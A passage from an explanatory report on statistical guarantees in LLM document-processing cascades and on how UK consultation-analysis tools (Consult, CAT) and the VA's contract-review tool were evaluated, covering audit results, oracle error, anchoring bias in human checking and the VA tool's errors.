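BARGAIN reduced oracle use by up to 86 per cent more than SUPG, averaged over eight datasets, when the target was the share of labels that match the oracle's. But Zeighami and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee recall on a collection with very few true cases without the risk of returning many irrelevant documents.

### An audit of the guarantees

Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, tested whether such systems meet their guarantees. They assembled 42 benchmarks from 23 combinations of dataset and question, using two proxies for most combinations. GPT-5.6-terra was the oracle for the text collections whose documents they could still obtain. They ran each system 1,000 times in each setting and counted a guarantee as broken only if the failure rate exceeded δ by more than chance could explain.

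| System | Broken guarantees, 70% target | Broken guarantees, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 71.4% of benchmarks | 90.5% of benchmarks |
| ScaleDoc | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| BARGAIN, extended to two thresholds | 0% | 0% |
| ACTIS | 0% | 0% |

These results are for a δ of 0.05. ScaleDoc, which uses a small neural network as its proxy, guarantees a minimum F1 score, so the audit measured its F1. Many of the failures were large. With a target of 95 per cent, the lower of LOTUS's precision and recall was typically 60 per cent, and 19 per cent in the worst case. ScaleDoc's F1 was typically 94.5 per cent, but 9 per cent in the worst case.

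Marchant and colleagues looked for causes in the papers and the released code. LOTUS estimates its margin from the variation in the sample. If the highest-scoring documents in the sample are all true cases, the variation is zero and so is the margin. A threshold with a real precision of 80 per cent has a 33 per cent chance of producing five true cases in a row, which could be enough to pass. LOTUS also samples high-scoring documents more heavily, but its code does not correct for this when estimating precision. ScaleDoc's code never uses δ, the allowed failure probability, so lowering it has no effect. The audit did not measure how much each fault contributed.

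LOTUS's developers tested their guarantee and found fewer failures than they had allowed. However, they used 50 runs on one fact-checking dataset, and a successful test on one collection is little evidence that the guarantee holds on others.

ACTIS, the replacement that Marchant and colleagues propose, requests oracle labels in batches of 100 and checks the thresholds after each batch. Repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test would eventually pass a bad threshold by luck. ACTIS instead uses tests that work like a series of bets, in which a running score starts at 1, rises when the labels suggest that a threshold meets the target, and falls when they do not. For a bad threshold, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the system checks. ACTIS divides δ equally between precision and recall, samples the most informative documents more often, and stops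 when another batch would use more oracle calls than it is likely to save.

The default version uses an approximate form of this test with extra checks for small samples. Without those checks, the guarantee failed in 3.6 per cent of settings at a δ of 0.05. A slower version avoids the approximation.

Meeting the guarantee removes much of the saving. The next table shows the share of documents sent to the oracle for a 95 per cent target. The "lowest possible" column shows what that share would be if the best thresholds were known in advance.

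| Dataset and proxy | Lowest possible | ACTIS | BARGAIN | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (one of six questions), GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 15.2% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| Review, GPT-5.6-luna | 10.2% | 32.8% | 65.3% | 7.4% |
| Court, GPT-5.6-luna | 44.5% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 22.3% |
| Wiki, Llama-3.2-1B | 91.7% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 55.6% |

In the PubMed row, the proxy was good enough to work alone, but ACTIS still needed oracle labels for 15 per cent of the documents to establish that. In the other three rows, LOTUS used fewer oracle calls than the minimum needed to meet the targets, so its apparent savings came from missing the targets.

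### When a cascade helps at all

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, examined why some cascades save so little. They define cascadeability as the largest share of documents that the proxy could settle at a given accuracy with ideal thresholds. A system may send most documents to the oracle because cascadeability is low or because it fails to find good thresholds.

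Cascadeability depends heavily on the question. For all four systems tested, it was above 95 per cent when the oracle was highly confident about a set of documents and below 35 per cent when the oracle was unsure. One of the hardest tasks was to decide whether the protagonist of a screenplay makes a critical decision based on false information. On that task, LOTUS could settle only 17 per cent of documents without the oracle, and BARGAIN only 5 per cent.

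Making fewer oracle calls does not always reduce the total cost, either. A system called Task Cascade has an AI agent design simpler questions for the proxy. On average, it settled 79 per cent of documents without the oracle, but designing and testing the questions made the system cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the oracle on every document.

In this study, LOTUS met a 95 per cent accuracy target in 982 of 1,000 runs. Two differences could explain why this seems to contradict the audit. First, accuracy, the share of all labels that match the oracle's, is a much easier target to meet when cases are rare. If the oracle would flag 5 per cent of documents, a cascade that rejects every document is 95 per cent accurate but gives a count of zero. Second, Hou and colleagues had to adapt LOTUS to this target, and their version corrects for the uneven sampling. An analyst who wants a reliable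 count should therefore ask for guarantees on precision and recall, even though they cost more.

### Splitting a target across stages

Each guarantee covers one operation, but a pipeline usually has several. Two filters that each keep 90 per cent of the documents an analyst wants together keep 81 per cent if their losses are independent, and 80 per cent if they lose entirely different documents.

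The result can be worse, because a filter's guarantee covers all the documents that meet its condition, and the analyst may want only some of them. Suppose the first filter looks for complaints and the second for letters from small businesses. Of 10,000 complaints, 2,000 come from small businesses. The first filter can lose 1,000 complaints and still meet its 90 per cent target. If all 1,000 are from small businesses, half of the documents the analyst wants are lost before the second filter runs.

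The chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the separate δs, whether or not the failures are related. The LOTUS experiments used a default δ of 0.2. With three such operations, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 60 per cent, or 49 per cent if the failures were independent.

An analyst can set the targets for each stage from the overall result they need. To keep 90 per cent of the wanted documents through three stages with a 5 per cent chance of failure, each stage may lose at most 3.3 per cent of them and have at most a 1.7 per cent chance of failure. Patel and colleagues mention that a system could divide an overall target in this way. The stricter targets require more oracle calls at every stage. Each target also has to apply to the documents wanted at the end, not just to those that meet one filter's condition.

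### Agreement with the oracle is not accuracy

All these guarantees treat the oracle's labels as the truth. For yes-or-no labels, the cascade's label is wrong if it matches a wrong oracle label or differs from a right one. If the cascade differs from the oracle on a share *d* of documents, and the oracle is wrong on a share *e*, the cascade's error rate lies between

|*d* − *e*| and *d* + *e*.

If the oracle is wrong on 10 per cent of documents, a cascade that agrees with it on 95 per cent could be wrong on 15 per cent.

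LOTUS's fact-checking experiment shows how high accuracy relative to an oracle can hide the oracle's own errors. Patel and colleagues report that the cascade was 99.8 per cent as accurate as the version that used the oracle throughout. Judged against human labels, the cascade was 91.0 per cent accurate and the oracle-only version was 91.2 per cent accurate. The cascade added very little error, but about 9 per cent of its answers were still wrong.

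The effect on a total can be much larger. Suppose the model in the earlier example of 100,000 documents serves as the oracle. It flags 6,659 documents, but only 4,410 of all the documents it labels are cases. A cascade that meets a guarantee of 95 per cent precision and recall against this oracle will report between 6,326 and 7,009 cases. Even the lower figure is 43 per cent too high.

The choice of oracle can matter more than anything the guarantee controls. Hou and colleagues used two models to check the same 489 contracts for a promise not to sue over or challenge intellectual property rights. Gemma 4 12B found one in 47 per cent of the contracts, and Qwen 3.6 27B in 19 per cent. Because these totals differ by 28 percentage points, at least one must be wrong by 14 points or more, and a cascade that matched that model perfectly would have the same error.

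Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle model may not match human labels. Their method also allows a person to act as the oracle, in which case the guarantee refers to human judgement. In a two-threshold cascade, however, people would have to label every document between the thresholds, which could be most of the Court dataset. If the analyst needs only a total, it is usually cheaper to have people check a random sample of the cascade's final labels, which measures the combined error of the oracle and the cascade.

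## Pipelines in government use: public consultations and contract review

The UK government is testing two LLM pipelines that sort and count the views people express in public consultations. Officials have checked tens of thousands of the labels these pipelines assigned, but they usually saw the model's label first, which makes errors look rarer than they are. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a much cruder pipeline to pick out contracts for possible cancellation.

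### How Consult and CAT work

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to analyse replies to public consultations. DSIT's *Consult*, an official record of how the tool works, describes a chain of prompts. The model first adds background to the consultation question and sorts the replies by whether they agree with the proposal. It then lists the themes it finds in batches of replies, merges similar ones and rewords them neutrally. Policy officials edit this list, and the model then assigns each reply any themes that apply. A dashboard shows how often each theme appeared.

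The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which uses Google's Gemini models. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), CAT reads the replies several times, each time in a different random order, and then merges the themes it finds. Officials compare the merged themes with a random sample of replies, which takes one to five hours per 100 replies. Several models then assign themes to each reply, and CAT keeps a theme for that reply only if a majority of the models assigned it.

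A theme missing from the final list has a count of zero, however well the model assigns the other themes. Without human help, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes (75 per cent) that people had identified independently. With both tools, officials therefore review the list before counting starts.

### Consult's test on disability benefits

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions consulted the public on reforms to disability benefits and employment support. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, each an answer to one of 17 questions. Reviewers saw each response next to the themes Consult had assigned to it and changed any they disagreed with. Half of the reviews took 19 seconds or less.

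In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked each response. In the second, one reviewer did.

| | Two reviewers compared with each other | Consult compared with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 17,000 | 70,738 |
| Identical themes | 65% | 73% |
| Average F1 | 0.710 | 0.816 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult assigns themes at least as well as people do. But the scores in the two columns come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Clearer themes could have raised the second score even if Consult is no better than a person at assigning them.

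Scores changed sharply between phases in a smaller test from the same evaluation, which used replies that a campaign had collected through its own website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, slightly below the 0.48 between the two sets of reviewers. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86. Only the first phase allows a comparison between Consult and people within the same phase, and there Consult was level with people or slightly behind them.

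Reviewers in the second phase of the main test added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. By their standard, Consult's counts were too low by a net 12,549, or about 18 for every 100 responses. The Incubator for AI suggests that people had a lower threshold than Consult for including a theme. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can tell how much of the gap is error and how much is a difference in strictness.

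Reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.5 per cent of responses, which the Incubator for AI takes as a sign that the list of themes had no major gaps. This evidence is reasonable but limited. The figure is an average over 17 questions, so a single question could have a larger gap. Reviewers who see the list may also fit an unusual point into the nearest theme.

The evaluation also compared respondents who reported a disability with those who did not, and F1 was almost the same for both (0.819 and 0.815). A large difference in overall accuracy is therefore unlikely, but the errors could still run in opposite directions, such as assigning a theme too often in one group and too rarely in the other.

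### The Scottish and water-sector tests

An earlier evaluation, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), covered a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and reported an F1 of 0.76. Reviewers made no changes to the themes assigned to 60 per cent of responses. Overall, they again added more themes than they removed (1,671 against 763).

The Scottish list of themes had clearer gaps. Reviewers marked 14 per cent of responses as "other", a label they used 793 times and Consult used 47 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to label negative comments. Looking back, though, the reviewers felt that most of the missing themes had been on the longer list that Consult produced before its final merging step. Checking only the final labels would not have shown that the merging step had dropped these themes.

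The third evaluation used responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for the AI against two groups of experts, and 0.74 for the two groups against each other.

According to the same announcement, Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. The comparison is uneven because Consult had two groups to agree with and each human group had only one. Suppose a third group of people matched each of the first two on 55 per cent of responses, and matched both on 35 per cent. It would match one or both on 55 + 55 − 35 = 75 per cent, even though it agreed with each group no more often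 than they agreed with each other.

### Why checking a visible answer understates error

Survey offices have the same problem when they check the codes clerks assign to written answers, such as job descriptions. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first clerk's code and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer without seeing the first code, and the office compares the two. Dependent verification is faster, but a checker may accept a plausible code without considering whether another would fit better. The Department for Transport calls this risk anchoring bias.

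When accuracy is measured by how often reviewers change the tool's labels, errors they miss count as correct labels. Let *e* be the share of responses that the tool labels wrongly and *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer notices. If reviewers correct only the errors they notice, they change a share *ed* of responses. For example, if the tool mislabels 30 per cent of responses and each reviewer notices 40 per cent of the errors, each reviewer changes 12 per cent of responses. The tool then appears to be 88 per cent accurate when it is really 70 per cent accurate.

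Dependent verification also distorts the comparison with people. If two reviewers notice errors independently, they disagree when exactly one of them notices, so they agree with each other on a share

1 − 2*ed*(1 − *d*)

of responses. In the example this is 85.6 per cent, which is lower than the tool's 88 per cent agreement with either reviewer. Whenever reviewers notice fewer than half of the errors, the tool will seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other, however inaccurate it is.

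Differences of opinion have a similar effect. If each reviewer changes a different random 10 per cent of responses as a matter of taste, the tool matches each of them on 90 per cent, but they match each other on only 80 per cent. This may explain part of the favourable comparison in Consult's main test, since all the reviewers started from Consult's themes. The effect does not always occur, as the first phase of the campaign test shows.

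Human coders seem to be just as lenient with one another. While preparing reference labels for CAT, two researchers at the Department for Transport separately coded 50 responses to one question and reached a kappa of 0.77. To save time on two further questions, each researcher coded one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. Their agreement on those questions was 0.99. The change in procedure is the most obvious reason for the higher agreement, though the questions were also different.

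Seeing the tool's answer first can also help reviewers. A tired reader may miss a theme in a long response but recognise it once the tool has pointed it out. In a blind test, that omission counts as the tool's mistake, so the test can overstate the tool's error. The best evaluation would randomly assign reviewers to check the same responses with or without seeing the tool's labels. Organisers could also plant wrong labels among those shown to measure *d* directly.

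### CAT with and without its answers on display

The Department for Transport tested CAT both ways, though on different questions.

| | People coded without seeing CAT's labels | People corrected CAT's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring probably explains some of the gap, but the table cannot show how much, because the tests also differed in other ways. Most of the answers in the blind test came from paid online participants and were labelled by trained crowdworkers. The other test used real responses about driving tests and about transport in Kharkiv, labelled by social researchers. The tool also improved during development.

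CAT's measured precision was lower when people coded blind, because it assigned many themes that they had not. When people saw CAT's labels, they removed very few. Either CAT made fewer unnecessary assignments on the second set of questions, or people accepted themes that they would not have chosen.

For some questions, the Department for Transport also measured how well people agreed with one another.

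| Human labels | Kappa between people | Kappa between CAT and people |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers coding blind, one question | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Crowdworkers coding blind, eight questions | 0.34–0.54 | 0.37–0.56 |
| Researchers correcting CAT's labels, one question | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The department concludes that CAT generally agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other. The crowdworker comparison supports this by a small margin. CAT clearly beat the human benchmark only on the question where researchers had seen its labels, and it fell well short on the question where trained researchers had coded blind. Each comparison with researchers used only 50 responses, so neither result is precise.

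Consult's developers got similar results in an early test described in DSIT's record. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to three questions, and a senior adviser decided the right answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the two policy advisers. It is unclear from the record whether anyone saw Consult's labels first. The version tested used GPT-4o, now an old model, so the current version may do better.

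### What theme ranks hide

The Incubator for AI argues that policymakers need to know which themes are most common more than they need exact counts. In the disability-benefits test, it ranked the themes for each question by Consult's counts and again by the reviewers' counts. Themes moved by half a place on average between the two rankings, and only four of 140 moved by more than two places. The comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, because small changes in their counts could move them a long way.

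A pipeline can rank themes almost correctly even when its counts are far off. On one question in the blind test, CAT's recall was 0.87 and its precision 0.61, which suggests that its counts were about 0.87/0.61 = 1.4 times the human counts. (This is approximate because the department averaged both measures over responses.) Yet CAT's ranking of the themes correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking.

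Ranks also depend on how much the themes differ in number of mentions. On another question, the correlation was only 0.51 because two-thirds of the themes had almost the same number of mentions. CAT's F1 was 0.71 on that question, higher than the 0.66 on the question with the 0.96 correlation.

An average movement can hide a change that matters, too. Makinson and colleagues publish the full counts for one Scottish question, of which these are the top three themes:

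| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | +27% |
| B | 277 | 329 | −16% |
| C | 109 | 142 | −23% |

Consult put the wrong theme first by the reviewers' standard, but the ten themes moved by an average of only 0.4 places. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three as unchanged because the same three themes appear in both lists. The errors also partly cancel in the overall total, which was 960 for Consult and 1,028 for the reviewers, a difference of 7 per cent.

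Some published reports give percentages as well as ranks. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult to help identify themes, asked people which outcome mattered most to them and invited those who chose "other" to explain. It reported climate resilience in 11 per cent of the 361 explanations, holistic water management in 10 per cent, and regulation and accountability in 9 per cent, but gave no uncertainty intervals. One percentage point is fewer than four explanations, so a few wrong labels could change the order.

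### What CAT's intervals leave out

CAT gives a 95 per cent interval for each theme's share. It uses bootstrapping, which means it draws 1,000 random samples with replacement from the labelled responses and calculates the theme's share in each. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those shares.

The Department for Transport says these intervals capture sampling uncertainty, or how much the share would vary if a different but comparable set of people had responded. But CAT labels every response, so its figures for the responses received have no sampling error. The intervals also do not apply to public opinion, because people choose whether to respond, as the department acknowledges.

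The resampling keeps CAT's labels, including any that are wrong. In the consultation on driving tests, CAT labelled about 25,600 responses per question. If it found a theme in 25 per cent of them, the interval would run from about 24.5 to 25.5 per cent. But if CAT over-assigned the theme at the rate implied by its average precision and recall in the blind test, the true share would be nearer 20 per cent. The interval also doesn't account for themes missing from the list, or for how the result might change with another model or prompt.

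The department first tried to measure uncertainty using the probabilities that the models gave to their own answers. This didn't work because the models appeared almost certain every time, even when human reviewers thought they were wrong. The department then chose bootstrapping as more practical, and it also tells users about the evaluation results. But users who see an interval one point wide next to a percentage are likely to read it as the margin of error for the whole analysis. Intervals based on a random sample that people had coded blind would include the labelling error.

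### The plan to stop reviewing every response

Officials reviewed every response in the Scottish test. In May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that Consult would soon handle major consultations without this full review. Officials would still review the themes and could use the dashboard to see how the tool had sorted responses.

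The government uses LLMs to analyse consultations mainly to cut costs. It estimates that the analysis takes officials about 75,000 days and costs £20 million a year. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that nobody should waste time on something AI can do "quicker and better". The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking every response, but Makinson and colleagues report that the reviewers were uneasy about trusting results with no human checks.

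The Department for Transport has made formal review of CAT's assignments optional. It prefers officials to spend their time on the list of themes and on interpreting the results, and advises them to report broad proportions rather than exact percentages. It estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. It also points out that people get tired and make mistakes, and that some large consultations previously had only a sample of their responses analysed.

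Ending full review need not make estimates of totals worse if reviewers code a random sample instead. At 19 seconds each, reviewing the 70,738 responses in the second phase of Consult's test would have taken about 373 hours, and probably more because some responses took much longer. Blind coding of 300 random responses to each of the 17 questions, at two minutes each, would take 170 hours. It would give each theme's share a margin of error of at most 5.7 percentage points, even without using Consult's labels, and the result would not depend on whether reviewers noticed Consult's mistakes. A dashboard search cannot replace such a sample, because officials choose what to look up.

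A sample of responses cannot meet every purpose of a consultation, because one response may contain an important argument that nobody else makes. DSIT also acknowledges legal concerns about ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". CAT tries to pick out rare but important points separately. The Water Commission had its experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. Human checking may also matter to the public. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label for ‘Consult’* quotes a member of the public who liked "the constant checking of it".

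According to *Building better government*, a page on the UK government's AI tools, the team had tested Consult on 26 live consultations and published evaluations of three. In July 2026, the government's *Consult* (2026) invited departments to join a waiting list ahead of a full rollout planned for 2027, so there is still time to add a blind sample to the standard process.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

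In February 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, started work at the VA on 17 March and finished the first version of a tool to review them on his second day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged, and asked experts in AI and procurement to examine them.

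The tool used older OpenAI models in two passes. In the first, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

ProPublica's analysis of the prompts reveals several of the errors that survey statisticians distinguish:

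| Type of error | What happened | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and sometimes an outdated version of the contract | Comparing the length of each file with the text sent, and its date with the current contract |
| Nonresponse | The model marked every field of one contract "not found" but still called it munchable | Setting aside records with missing fields |
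| Measurement | The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 | Counting repeated values, or comparing them with public spending records |
| Specification | The prompt did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant" | Asking VA contract staff to judge some contracts without seeing the prompt |

The false values alone would add up to $37.4 billion. An overseer could have suspected an error without reading any contracts, because 1,100 separate contracts are very unlikely to have the same price. The tool also didn't need a model for this step, since public databases already held the correct amounts.

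The second pass used the same truncated text as the first, so it could not recover what the first had missed. If the description of the work began on page ten, neither pass included it. The contract with no extracted details was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model's output classified it as meeting the criteria for cancellation, based on the lack of evidence of direct clinical support and an assumption that the contract was for administrative services.

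The prompt also biased the model toward flagging too many contracts. It exempted "direct patient care" but gave little information about the services hospitals need to provide it. For example, the model flagged contracts for internet connections as too far removed from patients. ProPublica found that the only clarifications added in response to past errors addressed contracts the model had failed to flag. Correcting only missed cases tends to increase false alarms.

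Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it, and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He also said no contract ended without human review.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times. He added that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

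It is unclear how well that review worked. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, so they knew how the tool had classified the contracts before they began. VA staff told ProPublica that in a round of cuts before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. An internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters. A reviewer under those conditions would probably miss many errors.

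By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples for a research project. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total, but did not give Congress the details Democrats had requested. It is therefore unknown how many cancellations resulted from the tool, or how many of the 2,000 flags were wrong.
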